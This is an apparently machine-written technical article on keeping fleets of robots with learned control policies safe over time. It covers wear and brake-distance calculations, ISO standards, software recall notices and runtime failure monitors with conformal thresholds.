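# Keeping robot fleets with learned policies safe through drift, updates, recalls and retirement

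## What robot fleets with learned policies are, and why their safety changes

A robot fleet is all the machines in service that run versions of the same software under one maker or operator. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and humanoids all work in fleets. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the control software rule by rule, and a factory arm repeated one path all day behind a fence. In many newer machines, a neural network trained on data controls the movement instead. The maker can replace the network remotely in an afternoon, while the motors and joints stay in service for years. Evidence that a machine was safe on the day of sale therefore goes out of date. Makers, operators and regulators have to find out when a machine has become less safe, correct it, check that the correction worked, and eventually retire the machine.

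### From camera image to movement

A learned policy is a neural network trained to turn sensor readings and instructions into a robot's movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that the best results so far in general-purpose handling of objects have come from large-scale learning from demonstration. People perform a task many times, often by steering the robot themselves, and training adjusts the network until its output matches what the demonstrators did in the same situation.

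A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Suppose the instruction is to put the blue box on the lower shelf. The model divides each camera image into small patches, then converts the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. A large network, usually one first trained on pictures and text from the web, combines the two, linking "blue box" to the patches where the box appears. A final stage converts the result into motor targets, which set a position or speed for each joint and how far to open the gripper. Many designs produce a short sequence of targets at once. The robot carries out part of the sequence, then takes new images, and the process repeats.

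This chain contains no rule about people or boxes that an engineer could read and check. The policy's behaviour is determined by millions or billions of numerical weights, and engineers find out what it does mainly by running it. Agia lists the problems that arise once a policy leaves the laboratory: everyday settings vary without limit, the robot meets situations that differ from its training data (which researchers call distribution shift), and errors compound. For example, a slightly misplaced grip leaves the box at an angle that few demonstrations contain, so the robot's next movement is less likely to be right.

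### A fleet of 1,000 robots

One imaginary fleet will serve as the example from here on. It consists of 1,000 mobile robots, each with an arm on a wide wheeled base, moving boxes in warehouses where people also work. Each robot runs for 2,000 hours a year, about what one full-time worker does, so the fleet accumulates 2 million hours of exposure a year. (Exposure means the hours, miles or tasks over which somebody counts incidents.)

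At that scale, rare faults happen regularly. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours would take an average of 50 years to appear on a single robot, but it happens about 20 times a year across the fleet.

Real general-purpose robots have logged far fewer hours than the example fleet would. Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid Digit, had logged a little over 65,000 hours of operation by September 2026 and was working at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The example fleet would pass that total in twelve days.

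### What the policy controls and what it does not

Makers of industrial machines put a safety-rated layer beneath the learned policy. This layer is conventionally engineered hardware and software that limits speed, force or position no matter what the policy commands. In the example robot, the policy sends its targets to the motor controllers, and a separate safety computer reads the wheel speeds and a laser scanner. If the robot goes too fast with something close by, the safety computer slows or stops it, whatever led the policy to issue the command.

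Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company reached this arrangement in stages. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over when communication failed. Its next step was an onboard controller, a small dedicated industrial computer that intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

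Safety engineers grade such a controller by how rarely it fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's controller provides safety functions at performance level d. On a scale from a to e, level d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. The example fleet runs 2 million hours a year, so it would have between 0.2 and 2 dangerous failures a year, and a failure hurts somebody only if it happens when the protection is needed. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable failure rate for a vision-language-action model working among people it has not encountered before.

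How much the safety-rated layer can do depends on the safety property in question. A safety property is a statement about a machine's behaviour that has to remain true for as long as the machine works within its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which its maker intends it. Take two for the example fleet:

- The base never moves faster than a set speed while a person is within a set distance.
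- When a person reaches into the space where the arm is working, the robot recognises this and keeps the arm clear.

The safety-rated layer can enforce the speed limit because a wheel sensor and a scanner measure speed and distance directly, and the scanner can treat anything the size of a person as a person. The evidence for this property remains valid however often the maker changes the policy, provided that the sensors and brakes work as they did. Recognising a reaching hand, however, requires interpreting the scene, because from the scanner's position a forearm coming between two shelves may look much like a carton that somebody is pushing through from the other side. The policy supplies that interpretation, and each new version may interpret the scene differently, so at least some of the evidence for this property must be gathered again each time. Runtime monitors, programs that watch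 a policy as it runs and raise an alarm when failure looks likely, can help, but they too make statistical judgments.

Having the safety-rated layer stop the arm whenever anything comes within reach avoids the problem, roughly as a fence does, but it also rules out most of the shared work customers want these robots to do. Agility's Digit robots all operated behind physical barriers before the fifth generation. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, said in a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. It uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect when people are close, then stops or sits down if necessary.

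That design puts a learned component inside a safety function, where makers used to rely on conventional engineering alone. Agility accepts that makers should therefore measure how often such a component fails and keep monitoring it after deployment for conditions nobody anticipated in development. The company is selling the robot, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of its confidence. The 65,000 hours are also weak evidence of how a new model behaves beside people, because the robots worked behind barriers during that time.

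### Safe states, and robots that fall over

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when it can no longer operate safely. This is easy for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The controller cuts the power, brakes clamp the joints, and the arm stays where it is. The example robots can do nearly the same because they have wide bases, though one that stops across a fire exit, or while holding a heavy box above somebody's feet, can still endanger people. Reaching a safe state is harder for a driverless car, because a car standing still in a fast lane is a hazard.

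A balancing robot falls if its power is cut, so even that basic safety measure is unavailable. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. After a catastrophic failure, a robot of that weight may fall on whatever is beneath it, and the report mentions pets, toddlers and elderly people. Collaborative robots, the kind that already work near people, keep contact forces low, but a falling humanoid can injure someone it was not touching before it fell.

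The usual answer is a category 1 stop, in which the robot keeps power in its motors while it slows down and cuts the power only afterwards. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that pressing Digit's emergency stop leaves the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling. Until then, safety depends on the battery, the motors and the balance software all working, so the robot may still fall if the fault that led to the stop is in one of them. According to Claims Journal's report, legged humanoids remain less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar machines on wheels.

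Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots at industrial sites, as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, explained in the proposal that opened its work on them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving about, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap with safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

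ISO 25785-1 is still a draft in late 2026. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, when committee members begin commenting on the text. Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which would mean publication around mid-2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The example fleet, which does not balance, would come under a separate ISO working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

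Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and most humanoids go elsewhere. Manufacturing accounted for 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and warehousing for 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Entertainment, research and the production of training data together accounted for more than 60%. Deployments in parks, shops and other public places drove most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

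A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would include a system of unique identifiers for individual robots, which would be useful in recalls, where makers formally correct or remove products with a safety defect.

### How many machines, and for how long

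Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

Humanoids are harder to count. Eastmoney cites Counterpoint figures of more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Estimates for the first half of the year vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives Counterpoint's count of 22,000, another firm's 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Shipment and production figures also don't show how many robots are in use. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker AgiBot had built 20,000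 humanoids by September, but that figure is only an upper limit on its fleet. AgiBot and its rival Unitree together hold about three-quarters of the market, so a fault in one company's software could affect a large share of all humanoids.

Industrial robots, cars and large pieces of hospital equipment commonly stay in use for ten years or more, whereas developers of learned policies may issue new versions every few weeks. If the robots in the example fleet last ten years and get a new version every four weeks, each robot will run about 130 versions before it is scrapped, and the fleet will run each version for about 154,000 hours before the next one replaces it. A fault that appears once in 100,000 hours will show up once or twice in that time, if at all. In the three years that ISO's timeline allows for writing a standard, the fleet will get 39 new versions.

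### Three ways safety changes after sale

As a robot wears, its joints loosen, its brakes lose grip, and its cameras shift in their mounts. According to Xinhua's report on humanoids in factories, continuous operation places heavy demands on durability, heat management and component life. Wear can undermine even the properties that the safety-rated layer enforces. For example, the speed limit near people assumes a certain stopping time, and worn brakes make that assumption false even though the speed sensor still reads correctly. Robots also wear at different rates, so the fleet's average may look healthy while a few machines are in poor condition.

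A robot's surroundings can change after its safety tests. A warehouse may install shinier flooring, change its box supplier, or take on temporary staff who have never worked beside a robot. Dust and reflections can disrupt perception, according to Xinhua. The tests then become less relevant, even though the robot and its software have not changed. Drift is the common name for changes in a machine's hardware, surroundings or use that make earlier safety evidence less applicable. Unlike wear, a change in the surroundings tends to affect a whole site at once.

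The software is the third thing to change, and the only one that the maker changes on purpose. A new version normally corrects known faults, but it can also introduce a regression, which is a fault in something the old version did correctly. A regression can reach all 1,000 robots overnight. However, the maker knows the date of the change and can test for regressions beforehand, neither of which is possible with a loosening joint.

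In practice the three overlap. A robot with a slightly loose wrist may run one version of the policy without trouble and drop boxes under the next, because the new version's training data came from newer arms. After a few years, the 1,000 robots in the example fleet differ from the machine that passed the original tests and from each other. They are in various states of repair, work on sites that have each changed in their own way, and run software that did not exist when the buyer signed the contract.

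## Wear, recalibration and inspection of robot hardware

Factories keep industrial robot arms safe over long service lives through routine maintenance. Technicians inspect each arm on a schedule, replace the parts that wear, measure how quickly it stops, and test it again after a repair. Nearly all of this applies to a robot with a learned policy, since a gearbox wears the same way whatever software drives it. Calibration is harder, however, because the policy may have no camera setting for a technician to correct. Wear is also harder to detect, because the policy may adjust its movements to make up for a loose joint.

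### Which parts wear, and how technicians check them

Each joint of a typical arm contains a motor, a gearbox, a brake and an encoder, which measures the joint's angle. As gear teeth wear, they develop a little free play, called backlash. The joint can then turn slightly while the motor stands still, so the gripper position calculated from an encoder on the motor side of the gearbox is slightly wrong. Cables that run through the joints bend with every movement until their wires crack, often causing intermittent faults before the cables fail completely. Makers commonly set service intervals at which technicians replace grease, gearboxes and cables, even if they still seem to work.

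Brakes wear mainly in sudden stops, when the power goes off at once and the brakes have to stop the arm by themselves. In a controlled stop, the motors slow the arm and the brakes only hold it afterwards. In a common test, the controller closes the brake and drives the motor against it with a known torque, and the joint should not move. A brake can pass this test and still take longer than before to stop a moving arm, so technicians also time real stops at full speed and load.

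Operators use condition monitoring to look for wear between inspections. A motor's current rises with the torque it has to produce, so if a joint needs more current than it did last year for the same movement, friction has probably increased. Vibration sensors can detect a damaged gear tooth, which strikes once per revolution and so produces a vibration at a frequency tied to the joint's speed. Both methods require comparing measurements taken during the same movement, under the same load and at the same temperature, because cold grease is stiffer.

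In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, advises employers to periodically check a robot's stopping performance, the safety distances around it and the settings of its safety functions after it passes its acceptance test on site. Comparing checksums is a quick way to check the settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters a setting. It cannot show brake wear, so the stopping test is still needed. OSHA also wants records of each inspection, including who did the work or what skills they had.

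Inspection also creates risks. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, not in normal operation. In one accident, a worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the sensor's signal, so the robot resumed its program and its arm struck the worker. Monthly inspection of the example fleet would put somebody close to a robot 12,000 times a year, so each check should be useful enough to justify the risk, and the power should be off whenever the check allows it.

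### How stopping time sets the safety distance

A robot that takes longer to stop needs more space around it. The current method for calculating that space is in ISO 13855, whose third edition appeared in November 2024. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the point where a protective device detects a person and the hazard, such that the hazardous movement ends before the person can reach it. For a fixed safeguard, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains, the formula is:

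S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 1,600 mm/s for walking, or 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm.
- T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. Engineers who measure it use the highest of ten results.
- D<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it responds.
- Z is an extra margin for matters such as measurement error or weakening brakes.

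Suppose a laser scanner guards an arm at a fixed station, and the arm stops 0.5 s after the scanner detects a person. Someone walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 800 mm in that time. With illustrative values of 850 mm for reach and 100 mm for the extra margin, the scanner has to detect people 1,750 mm from the arm. If worn brakes add 0.1 s to the stopping time, the person covers 960 mm and the required distance rises to 1,910 mm. The scanner still triggers at 1,750 mm because nobody has changed its setting. The 100 mm margin covers only part of the 160 mm shortfall, so a person can reach the arm while it is still moving.

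Wear costs more distance on a moving robot, because the robot travels towards the person while it brakes. The 2024 edition added a calculation for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown. It adds a term for the machine's own movement:

S<sub>M</sub> = v₀T − (d/2)t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2)t<sub>SRP/CS</sub>²

Here v₀ is the machine's initial speed, d its deceleration, t<sub>m</sub> the braking time, a any acceleration before braking begins, and t<sub>SRP/CS</sub> the response time of the safety controls. Suppose one of the example robots is moving at a steady 1,500 mm/s, its controls respond in 0.2 s, and its brakes lose a third of their strength.

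| | New brakes | Worn brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 3,000 mm/s² | 2,000 mm/s² |
| Total time to stop | 0.70 s | 0.95 s |
| Distance the person walks | 1,120 mm | 1,520 mm |
| Distance the robot travels | 675 mm | 863 mm |
| Total, before reach and margin | 1,795 mm | 2,383 mm |

The worn robot needs almost 60 cm more clear space, and two-thirds of the increase is the extra distance the person can walk while the robot stops. The robot already records wheel speed, so it could measure this wear itself by logging its deceleration at every stop. If the brakes weaken, the maker could then reduce that robot's top speed well before the next inspection. The log should also include speed and load, because stops at low speed or without a load would make the brakes seem better than they are.

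The formula in ISO 13855 does not account for people who run, jump or fall, or for anyone under 14. The standard also excludes risks from the failure of mechanical parts. A broken joint can let an arm drop or swing however far away the scanner detects somebody, so the joints still need inspection even when the spacing is correct.

### What ISO 10218 covers after a change or repair

A new edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, came out in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), applies to the robot as its maker supplies it. The maker's handbook must cover stopping, maintenance, and changing or adding component parts. A mandatory annex covers measuring stopping time and distance. The standard also includes safety functions that limit stopping time and distance, which are useful because the robot has to stay within those limits throughout its life.

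Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* applies to the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the guards. It has a clause on maintenance and others on verifying the guards, the protective devices, the settings of the safety functions and the limits on how hard a robot may press against a person. A table in ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak edition of the European version, links the maintenance instructions to EU requirements on machinery maintenance, errors in fitting parts, and parts breaking up during operation. The instructions therefore have to address the hazard of incorrect reassembly.

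After replacing a gearbox or a motor, the technician resets the joint's zero position, because the new part rarely lines up exactly with the old one, and confirms the settings for the gripper and the load. The technician then times how long the robot takes to stop and compares the safety settings with the approved record. A robot with a learned policy also needs to run a fixed set of tasks, so that the results can be compared with those from before the repair. The need for this extra step is inferred from how learned policies work, since neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause on them. A large enough change can also mean that the machine must be approved again.

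For a fleet like the one in the example, the new edition still does not cover the hazards of driving around. Part 2 of ISO (2025) also cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and when a reference is dated, only that edition applies. An integrator who follows Part 2 exactly therefore uses a superseded edition that lacks the new calculation for mobile machines.

The ISO texts address makers and integrators more than the company that owns the robot, which does most of the maintenance. The United States has tried to fill that gap. According to The Robot Report, US and Canadian experts developed a third part, approved in October 2025, for user requirements that the ISO standards do not cover. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says it covers safe operation, risk assessment and personnel safety. A separate American series covers industrial mobile robots and fits the example robots better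 than ISO 10218 does. ANSI lists a 2023 part of that series that includes fleets and a 2026 part on user responsibilities.

### Recalibrating a robot that has no camera setting

Vibration, knocks and repairs shift cameras in their mounts. If a camera turns by 1 degree, an object 0.8 m away appears about 14 mm from its real position (0.8 m × tan 1°), which is enough to put a gripper finger on the edge of a box instead of beside it.

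A conventional robot stores its camera's position and angle as a short list of numbers, which its software uses to convert a point in the image into a point the arm can reach. To recalibrate, a technician has the arm hold a printed pattern in front of the camera in several poses. The software compares where the pattern appears in the image with where the arm put it, then calculates new numbers that correct for any shift in the camera without moving it back.

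Many learned policies have no such list. During training, the network picked up the relation between image and movement from cameras mounted in particular places, and that relation is spread across its weights. A technician who finds the camera 1 degree out has three main options:

- Turn the camera back, using a reference image from the day of installation to check the angle.
- Correct each image in software before the policy receives it. This works well for a camera that has only rotated, apart from a strip lost at the edge. It works less well for a camera that has shifted sideways, because near objects then move in the image more than distant ones.
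- Retrain the policy with images from many camera positions, so that it tolerates small shifts. This changes the policy for the whole fleet, and the maker has to test it again.

The 14 mm figure comes from geometry and does not predict how often a policy will fail. A policy with a second camera on the wrist can correct the error as the gripper closes in, because that camera shows the gripper and the box together. A policy with only a head camera may miss by the full amount. The maker has to measure the effect by deliberately turning the head camera, in steps of perhaps half a degree, and recording how often the robot succeeds at each step. The results give technicians a tolerance to check against, as they already have for brakes.

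### How a policy can hide wear

According to OSHA, the programs that run conventional robots "do not account for cumulative mechanical part failure". The agency lists this as a source of danger, but the uncorrected errors also make wear easier to notice. If a joint on a conventional arm sags by 3 mm, the arm repeats its path 3 mm too low, and somebody soon notices that the parts are crooked.

A learned policy that uses camera images of its gripper may compensate for wear and so hide it. Suppose play in a shoulder joint lets the gripper sag by 3 mm. The images show the gripper slightly low, so the policy commands a slightly higher position, as it would for any small misalignment in its training data, and the box still reaches the shelf. Over the next year the sag grows to 10 mm and the correction grows with it, while the success rate barely changes. Then the robot picks up an unusually heavy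 box, or a shelf blocks the camera's view at a critical moment, and the correction is no longer enough.

This account is an inference from how such policies work, and how far it applies will vary by maker. Compensating for a little wear is also useful because the robot drops fewer boxes, but it means task success is no longer an early sign of mechanical trouble. Alarms that use the policy's internal signals may not help much either, because those signals can stay normal when the policy handles a worn joint well.

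Learned policies also make ordinary condition monitoring harder. A factory arm that repeats one path produces motor current readings that are easy to compare over time, but a learned policy reaches for each box a little differently. In the example fleet, each new version of the policy may also move faster or hold the arm at another angle. Motor current could then jump across all 1,000 robots on the night of an update with no change in the hardware, which would make a real rise in friction on one robot hard to detect.

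A scripted test avoids both problems. Once a week, with nobody nearby, the controller bypasses the policy and moves each joint through the same routine. It records motor current, vibration and the final position of the gripper, which a camera checks against a mark on the robot's base. Because the routine doesn't change between versions, technicians can compare a robot's results in its eighth year with those from its first. A five-minute test takes a little over four hours a year per robot, or about 0.2% of its working time.

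### Figure's robots at BMW

Public data on how humanoid hardware ages comes mostly from the makers. Figure, an American robot maker, gives the most detailed account of a long factory deployment in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which covers eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. According to the company's own figures, they ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and took an estimated 1.2 million steps.

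The forearm failed more often than any other part. It has to fit three directions of movement into a small space and get rid of the heat, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the moving cables, so each wrist motor controller communicates directly with the main computer. Moving cables are a familiar weak point in factory arms, and probably in these robots too.

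The robots also needed accurate calibration because they had to place parts to within 5 mm, and at a distance of 0.8 m, a camera rotation of only about 0.36 degrees causes an error that large. Figure built field-calibration tools to make performance consistent across robots, which suggests that the differences between them were large enough to matter.

The account is less useful as evidence of reliability. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. It set targets of more than 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions but, as Assembly Magazine notes, did not share data on how well the robots met them. The robots also ran for only 1,250 hours, which one robot in the example fleet would work in seven and a half months. Even if they had no dangerous hardware failures in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in about 420 hours (by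 a standard rule, three divided by the hours observed gives the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, the example fleet would have around 4,800 dangerous failures a year.

Figure then retired the whole Figure 02 fleet. BMW announced in June 2026 that it would deploy Figure 03 at the same plant, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026). Redesigning a weak forearm is sensible, but the new wrist starts without a service record, and retiring a model after about a year means that nobody learns how it would have worn by its fifth year. Evidence about ten-year wear therefore still comes from factory arms, which are bolted down and do not absorb the shock of 1.2 million footsteps.

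### When software damages the hardware

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that often work near people, has published a series of notices about faults in its conventional control software. Its March 2025 notice, *Software improvement to improve detection of mechanical damage*, warned owners of the UR20 and UR30 that the safety control system could stop the arm too harshly when it registered an internal fault under extreme conditions. Each such stop damaged the joints slightly, and the accumulated damage could eventually cause a joint to fail catastrophically and seriously injure or kill a person within reach.

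The company found the problem in its own testing and had no reports of failures in the field. It affected versions 5.15.0 to 5.21.0 of the PolyScope control software and versions 10.6.0 to 10.7.0 of the newer PolyScope X. An older long-term support version, 5.12, did not have the fault, so two identical arms of the same age could have worn differently because they ran different software. A maintenance plan based only on operating hours would not have accounted for this difference.

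Owners had to install at least version 5.21.2 or 10.7.1. The update ended the harsh stops but could not repair joints that were already damaged, so Universal Robots added a function that detects an approaching joint failure. If a robot displays a particular safety message after the update, the owner must not restart it, and the company repairs it free of charge. Owners also had to confirm by email that they had received the notice.

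A second fault affected later software. In October 2025, Universal Robots' *Software error interferes with Emergency Stop's removal of power* (2025) reported that, in unusual circumstances, pressing the emergency button would stop the arm but leave its motors powered. This violates the requirement that a category 1 stop end with the power off. The error affected versions 5.22 to 5.23 and 10.9 to 10.10, on all UR Series robots and some of the e-Series. The company again found the fault in internal testing and had no reports of it from the field.

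Universal Robots judged that the error created no risk of injury, because the safety system keeps monitoring the stationary arm and cuts the power immediately if it moves. The argument is reasonable as long as the monitoring works, but it leaves the monitoring as the only protection when the owner expects the power to be off. A technician who relied on the emergency button to cut the power before reaching into the arm would have been working on a live machine. OSHA's guidance is to isolate and lock off the power before maintenance, which protects the technician even if the button doesn't work properly.

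An owner who installed version 5.22 in response to the March notice, as its wording allowed, removed the harsh stops but introduced the emergency-stop error. Universal Robots corrected that error in version 5.24. In March 2026, Universal Robots' *All UR robots using software versions 5.17.0 … 5.25.0* (2026) reported that some software services kept running when the screen showed them as disabled, a fault whose affected range includes 5.24. Each update was still worth installing, since joint failure was the most serious of these hazards. But owners could not assume that an arm would stay up to date, and they needed a record of which version each arm had run and for how long.

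Software updates can also make old hardware safer. Universal Robots' earlier *Safety notice for all UR3, UR5, UR10 CB3 (Generation 3) robots* concerned arms that could move unexpectedly after an encoder fault. With software version 3.12 or higher, the robot stops instead. These versions also monitor the power supply and cut power to the arm if the voltage exceeds a limit, because an undetected over-voltage could cause a fire.

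None of these notices involved a learned policy, but a learned policy probably gives software more ways to wear out joints. A new policy version that approaches people a little faster may trigger more protective stops, and one that makes small, jerky corrections reverses the gears more often. If an update causes one extra hard stop per hour, each robot in the example fleet makes 2,000 more a year. A version that completes more tasks may still be a poor one if it wears out the wrists in half the time. The maker can watch for this by comparing counts of hard stops and reversals for each joint before and after every release.

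## Detecting failing behaviour while a robot runs

Runtime monitors are meant to warn that a robot is about to fail during a task, for example by dropping the box it is carrying, which a weekly test of the joints cannot do. In simulation, the best of them detect about four failures in five. They also raise alarms on runs that would have succeeded, and they become less reliable when the robot's surroundings change.

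Suppose one of the example robots is lifting a box onto a shelf. Several times a second, its monitor uses camera images, planned movements or the policy's internal activity to compute a score for the risk of failure. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor triggers a response, such as pausing the arm or calling a person.

### What monitors measure

Many policies replan before the robot finishes the previous plan, so successive plans overlap. If the robot plans 16 movements and makes eight before replanning, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A policy that reaches for the left side of a box in one plan and the right side in the next is probably failing or about to fail.

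Sentinel, a monitor that Agia helped develop, uses this overlap in STAC, the first of its two detectors. Because the policy can produce different plans from the same image, STAC samples a set of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between successive sets where they overlap. Comparing sets makes a false alarm less likely when the policy switches between two equally good routes.

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by repeatedly planning to push a box against the wrong shelf. Sentinel's second detector therefore uses a vision-language model, a general model that answers questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing. Neither detector needs examples of failure. Agia tested Sentinel on policies that closed boxes and covered objects in simulation, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

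Both detectors need a lot of computation. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that repeated sampling is too slow for real-time use, and that vision-language models tend to detect failures only after they have fully developed. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and ran over 2,000 times faster.

Hide-and-Seek is fast because it uses numbers that the policy has already computed. While a network works out the next movement, it produces long lists of intermediate values called activations. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends an earlier monitor called SAFE, which feeds the activations from just before the final layer into a small second network, called a probe. The probe outputs the risk that the run will eventually fail. Researchers train it on past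 runs labelled as successes or failures, and leave the policy unchanged.

The labels cause a problem because they apply to whole runs. If a robot grips a box correctly, carries it across the aisle and drops it at the shelf, SAFE's training data label every step as failing, including the good grip. Hide-and-Seek makes two weaker demands. The worst moment of a failed run must score higher than the worst moment of a successful one, and a failed run's average score must be higher after its sharpest rise than before. With this change, Park and colleagues improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best comparable probe. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: failures detected, and successful runs without an alarm. Guessing scores 50%.)

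A robot can also look fine just before a movement that will knock the box over. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates the result of a movement before the robot makes it. They first train a detector that compresses the camera images into a short numerical summary and converts it into a risk score. For a failed run, the target score rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, since early images usually look normal. They then freeze the detector and train a predictor to estimate the next summary from the current one and the proposed movements. The detector scores this estimate as if it came from real images, and ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted score crosses its threshold.

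### Setting the threshold

A risk score of 0.7 means little until somebody knows what scores successful runs normally reach. Conformal prediction, the method that SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and ReAP use, sets the threshold from such runs. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, and record the highest score in each.
2. Rank these scores from smallest to largest.
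3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, a, and set the threshold at the score with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 99 and a = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks between 96th and 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than a.

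The calculation uses only successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of failures the monitor misses. A program that output random numbers would have the same guarantee.

A lower false-alarm rate requires more runs. The rank k cannot be larger than n, so n must be at least 1/a − 1, which is 19 runs for a rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs that the maker might have collected. One set of 99 may contain unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too strict. With a target of 5%, the true rate will be between about 2% and 10% for 95% of such sets. With 999 runs, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

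Scores also rise and fall during a normal run, for example when the gripper closes. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes with time:

δ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + q

Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the average score of successful runs at step t, and q is a fixed margin. The maker finds the largest amount by which each calibration run's score exceeded μ<sub>t</sub>, ranks these amounts, and chooses q by the same rule as before.

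Warning thresholds should be set by ranking whole runs, not single steps. A run has many steps, so a threshold based on single steps has many chances to trigger a warning. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) attached simple probes to OpenVLA, a publicly released vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, as it controlled a robot arm in five tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household jobs. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for individual steps under ordinary conditions, and their best probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per ordinary run. OpenVLA succeeded in only 57 of 100 ordinary runs in their main experiment, so some warnings may have been justified. But the count comes from the runs used to set the threshold, and new runs could easily produce more.

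### How many failures monitors detect

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with earlier monitors on LIBERO-10, using OpenVLA and another vision-language-action model, π0. They report balanced accuracy, the average time of the first alarm, and a combined score that rewards early detection. The detection and false-alarm rates follow from these figures. The combined score is

B = ½[(1 − T) + N]

where T is the average time of the first alarm as a fraction of the run, counting a missed failure as 1, and N is the share of successful runs without an alarm. For ReAP on OpenVLA, B is 0.701 and T is 0.326, so N = 2 × 0.701 − 0.674 = 0.728, and the false-alarm rate is about 27%. The balanced accuracy of 0.770 then gives a detection rate of 2 × 0.770 − 0.728, or about 81%.

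The table shows the results of this calculation. SAFE refers here to the version with the simplest probe, and FIPER is a monitor that combines a measure of how unfamiliar the images are with a measure of uncertainty about the next movement.

| Policy | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs | Average first alarm when it detected a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 17% of the way through |
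| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 27% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 69% | 7% | 73% |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| π0 | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 26% |
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 79% | 19% |

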